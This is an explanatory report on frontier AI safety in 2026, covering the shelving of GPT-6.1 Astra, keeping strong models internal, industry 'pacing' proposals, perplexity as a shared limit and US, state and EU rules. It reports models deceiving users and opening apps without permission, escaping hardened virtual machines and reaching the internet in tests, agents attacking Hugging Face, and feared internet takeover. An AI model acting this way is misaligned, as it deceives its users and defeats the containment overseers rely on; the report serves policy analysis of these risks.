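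The framework covers release much more fully than training. On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power.

OpenAI gave up an upgrade when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which Gangwar describes as a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But it still had new products to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out the week before. GPT-6.1 Astra had more worrying faults than GPT-6 Astra, but the public knows less about it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a very detailed system card, while information about GPT-6.1 Astra comes largely from press reports.

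OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz (November 2026) noted in *AI #195*. By the middle of the month it was one of the two highest-ranked models in Artificial Analysis's tests. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had planned. Under the same framework, the company's leaders again had the final decision. A high ranking shows that the model is capable, but not that OpenAI has fixed the tendency to deceive that led it to shelve the previous version. Seven weeks is a short time to fix that, though it may have been enough if the fault came from a late stage of training.

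### How much restraint this shows

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during this period. Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks to 18 November. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, was available only to selected users but took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking in late October, around the time GPT-6.1 Astra should have been on sale. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Anthropic followed in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI held back a finished model while its competitors advanced, which is much better evidence of restraint than any statement by its chief executive.

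Some of that restraint was also good business. An agent that lies to its users and opens their apps without permission is hard to sell because it harms the customers themselves. A model that helps someone attack a hospital can still satisfy the paying customer, because the harm falls on other people. OpenAI's decision to block nearly all exploit-writing for ordinary users of GPT-6 Astra is therefore better evidence of how it handles misuse under competition than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, since the block made the product worse for paying customers in order to protect others.

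OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the July accident, and a second accident would have been far more damaging. It had two good reasons to slow down in August. It has published nothing that shows how much each one mattered, so it is hard to know whether it would have paused training without that scrutiny.

All these delays lasted weeks. OpenAI wrote in its November account that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but GPT-6.2 Astra was at or near the top of the rankings soon after it came out. OpenAI could evidently delay a release by weeks and remain competitive. Nobody yet knows what it would do if a fault took six months to fix and Google was selling a better model throughout.

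### Keeping the strongest models internal

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be sold safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

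OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back. Six days later it paused the general release of new advanced models.

The reported views of staff are weaker evidence than test results, but they fit what OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company used its strongest models to attack its own training environment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. In another test, GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of 22 programs chosen to resemble those in OpenAI's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into one. OpenAI says that its security does not depend on these programs alone.

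Keeping a model internal prevents much misuse because outsiders cannot send it requests. Suppose 100 million people can use a public model and one in a million wants to carry out a serious attack with it. If safeguards stop 99 of those 100 attackers, one succeeds. If the developer instead restricts the model to 5,000 employees, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious or working for someone who is, the expected number of attackers falls to 0.5. If nothing blocks them, the expected number of successful attacks is also 0.5, which is half the risk of public release, and all of it now comes from inside the company. Internal monitoring that stopped four in five of these attackers would reduce the figure to 0.1.

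That example leaves out theft, and a model too dangerous to sell is especially attractive to thieves. It also leaves out Altman's second fear, that AI could concentrate enormous power in one company. A laboratory that keeps the best model for its own staff is moving in that direction. Defenders outside the company would also lose the chance to use the model to find flaws. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

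Keeping a model internal does even less to prevent misalignment, because a developer's own agents often work with its code and research systems. The July accident happened during a test, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in a similar comparison was about 0.13%. At half that rate, 100,000 internal tasks a day would still produce about 65 serious flags.

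A developer that stops releasing its best models loses its usual occasion for publishing a system card. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The publishing rules would matter most for a model that is never released, since no customer or independent researcher could test it.

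## Developers' calls for common limits in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to slow down, and neither could make a rival do the same. Between July and November, staff and leaders at both companies asked for limits that would apply to every leading developer, an approach they called "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when companies develop systems above a chosen level of capability, either in one country or worldwide.

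### What each proposal would limit

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signers that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

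The signers wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign together. OpenAI also endorsed the letter and said it expected the world to need a slower pace "at some point in the future" (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

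By September the future had come closer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown, in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
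3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI set out its own position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting before adjourning. One request, prompted by the July accident, was that a company be required to promptly notify another organisation in writing if the company's model breaks through that organisation's security during a test.

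In November Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Two more proposals came from OpenAI that month. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested a shared measure of progress as the basis for common limits. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

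| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What would trigger it | A developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet, only tools for slowing automated AI development | Left open | A future need to slow down | Left open |
| Amodei, September | The rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators inside each company | The present speed of progress | Governments would require evaluators, but wider limits need agreement |
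| Lehane, September | Systems that miss shared safety standards | Independent assessors | A model's capabilities | Would break federal law, if Congress passed one |
| Amodei, November | Risky training, and how soon a model helps build its successor | Outside testers, auditors and embedded evaluators | A risk assessment, or a much stronger model | Government could block its training |
| Pachocki, November | Development past an agreed score | Developers, using shared tests | Perplexity and other measurements | Could ignore a voluntary standard |
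| OpenAI, 30 November | The capability of superintelligence relative to people | Nobody named | A series of capability thresholds | Nothing stated |

Amodei's November outline is the most useful of these because it gives someone the power to stop a company. OpenAI's 30 November proposal is the vaguest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not set the first limit, choose a checker or name a penalty. Its limits would also loosen as safety methods improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI does want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, but a threshold without a number cannot restrain any developer.

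Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the same complaint about the whole debate, that "no one knows what that means". Outsiders have made more specific proposals. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor to verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. An auditor could check such a cap without judging how dangerous any model is.

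### Perplexity as a shared measure

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probability *p* it gave to the one that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

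Suppose a sentence has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The four logarithms add up to −3.22, so the log-perplexity is 3.22 / 4, or about 0.80. A better model that gave 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 would have a lower log-perplexity, about 0.63. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the example, the typical probability these models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

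OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that he did not say where the first limit should be. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous skill will appear next. Publishing the scores also had a drawback for OpenAI, because it showed competitors how far along its models were.

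However, the scores are hard to compare between companies. If another developer's software split the same four-token sentence into five tokens, the same total of 3.22 would give a score of 0.64 instead of 0.80, even though the model was no better. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. Developers could divide by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

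Perplexity also does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the data but warning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, Anthropic's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capability, while its reasoning model o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

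A cap on perplexity might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. A cap would at most halve the speed of progress if leading closed models behave similarly, though Ivanov doubts anyone can assume they do.

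Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not reliably show how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, have the same pretraining loss because they differ only in their safeguards. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do" once it has access to real systems. Pachocki's plan partly answers this objection, because it uses the score only to determine when developers must show that they can monitor their models. Anthropic wants to add measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, but none of these would show how well a company's safeguards stop malicious users.

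### Misuse and loss of control

Most of the proposed limits address loss of control. Amodei mentions cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but his two reasons for slowing down are self-improving AI and the Hugging Face agents. Pachocki's milestone and OpenAI's first threshold both depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so a model that openly followed a terrorist's instructions would pass that test.

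OpenAI's September statement does more about misuse. Lehane backed a California bill, AB 1864, that would require sellers of synthetic DNA and makers of the machines that produce it to follow federal screening standards. Screening would hinder an attacker whichever chatbot had helped with the plan, including a downloaded one with no safeguards. The bill is perhaps the best measure against misuse in any of the developers' proposals, though it would mostly regulate companies other than the developers themselves. The risk assessments and outside tests in Amodei's November outline could also cover misuse, depending on what lawmakers ask developers to test.

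Slower progress would help against misuse by giving defenders more time. After the July accident, Altman said that pacing might be needed for society to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with the months that volunteers have needed to fix the flaws Claude found, and it would not prevent misuse of models already in circulation.

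### What the law already requires

Three sets of rules apply to leading developers or soon will. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | Much the same, with a new state oversight office | Assess systemic risks, reduce them and judge whether what remains is acceptable |
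| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What developers still decide | Thresholds, safeguards and whether to release | Thresholds, safeguards and whether to release | Whether to sign, and how much risk is acceptable |

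SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that evade human control, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A large attack in which a person directed the model at each stage, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, might therefore fall outside the definition.

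The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and moved close to California's law. In both states, a developer with weak safeguards can comply by describing them honestly and reporting its accidents. Neither state sets a minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks.

The European code comes closest to a common limit. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers that sign must define in advance how much risk they will accept, though each sets its own level. They must also hold back any model whose risk is unacceptable and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

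In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and the European code. The company said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can therefore weaken those practices without breaking the law, so common limits would add protection even for a careful company.

### International declarations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

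Shared alerts could be useful, but the words "where appropriate" let a company decide against outside testing for its next model. Google's absence is also serious, since it is one of the three leading developers.

Altman has described a White House accord under which laboratories agreed to establish safety standards, and Amodei says it recommended embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a sensible place for the two rivals to start because it needs far less trust than a limit on training. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

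### Regulatory capture and open-weight competitors

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is real and dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself when Amodei's company is winning. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in the subtitle of *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their commercial lead. The charge of regulatory capture goes further than the charge that warnings are marketing, because a rule can keep a competitor out even if no customer believes the warning.

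Compliance costs could favour large companies. If evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million. Lehane responds that the rules should cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), instead wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would usually ask for the opposite on both points. The details could still favour Anthropic, so public bodies should write the tests, choose the evaluators and pay them.

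Open-weight developers worry that common limits could prevent them from releasing their models. If a law required monitoring of everyone who uses a dangerous model, no developer could publish that model's weights and comply. A fixed capability threshold that only the leading laboratories reach today would also cover open models within months, because they follow so closely. Lehane says that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and OpenAI signed a letter in support of open models in July. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it. Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban, although it wants a crackdown on distillation, in which competitors copy its models' abilities on a large scale.

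No wording of the rules can entirely resolve the conflict. Once a model is capable enough to need monitoring, a rule must either stop the release of its weights or exempt open weights and protect nobody from its misuse. The fairest approach would be to apply the same worst-case test to every developer and restrict only models that fail it.

### China and antitrust law

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's main objection in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports his view that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

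Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills on exports and chip security. Lifland and colleagues argue that pacing American AI development would itself slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

The strength of this argument depends on how often developers have to wait. Government testers put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind American ones. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two or three months of that lead. Three in a row would use up six to nine months, or all of it, if Chinese developers kept their present speed. This estimate is too pessimistic if they rely heavily on copying, but nobody has measured how heavily they do. One short wait is therefore much easier to defend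 than a series of waits without an agreement with China.

American antitrust law is a separate obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Such agreements would leave customers paying more and getting less. Three companies that jointly delayed their best models could look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

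Kaplan describes a way around the antitrust problem, in which each laboratory individually adopts the same published limit. That is probably safer legally, but any company could drop the limit when it hurt its business. OpenAI argues that careful laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind. It says it bore "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed environment. Altman said that month that no company should let its safety depend on its rivals, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. A law that applied to everyone would solve the antitrust problem and stop companies from using their rivals as an excuse for weaker safeguards.

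### Companies that opposed the rules they now support

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. In its September statement, OpenAI endorsed four newer California bills, which cover independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people and DNA screening. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said the recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider.

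Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, responded skeptically that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In its statement that week, OpenAI said it supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. Brockman, who signed the 30 November proposal, had also helped fund a political group that campaigned against Bores.

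Developers could plausibly have changed their minds after an accident like July's, and critics who want stricter rules should welcome that. But a company gives up little by endorsing common limits in public. Its lobbyists' requests when lawmakers write the definitions, penalties and exemptions are a better test of its position, though much of that work happens in private.

### After the November elections

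In early December the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI safety. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* says strong legislation has become much more likely, though AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local contests.

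Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Given Bessent's position, a law that slows training will probably be harder to pass than one on testing and incident reports. Congress also has to decide whether a federal law would replace the states' rules. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further, while OpenAI wants them to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt. If Congress set a weak national standard and blocked stronger state laws, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.
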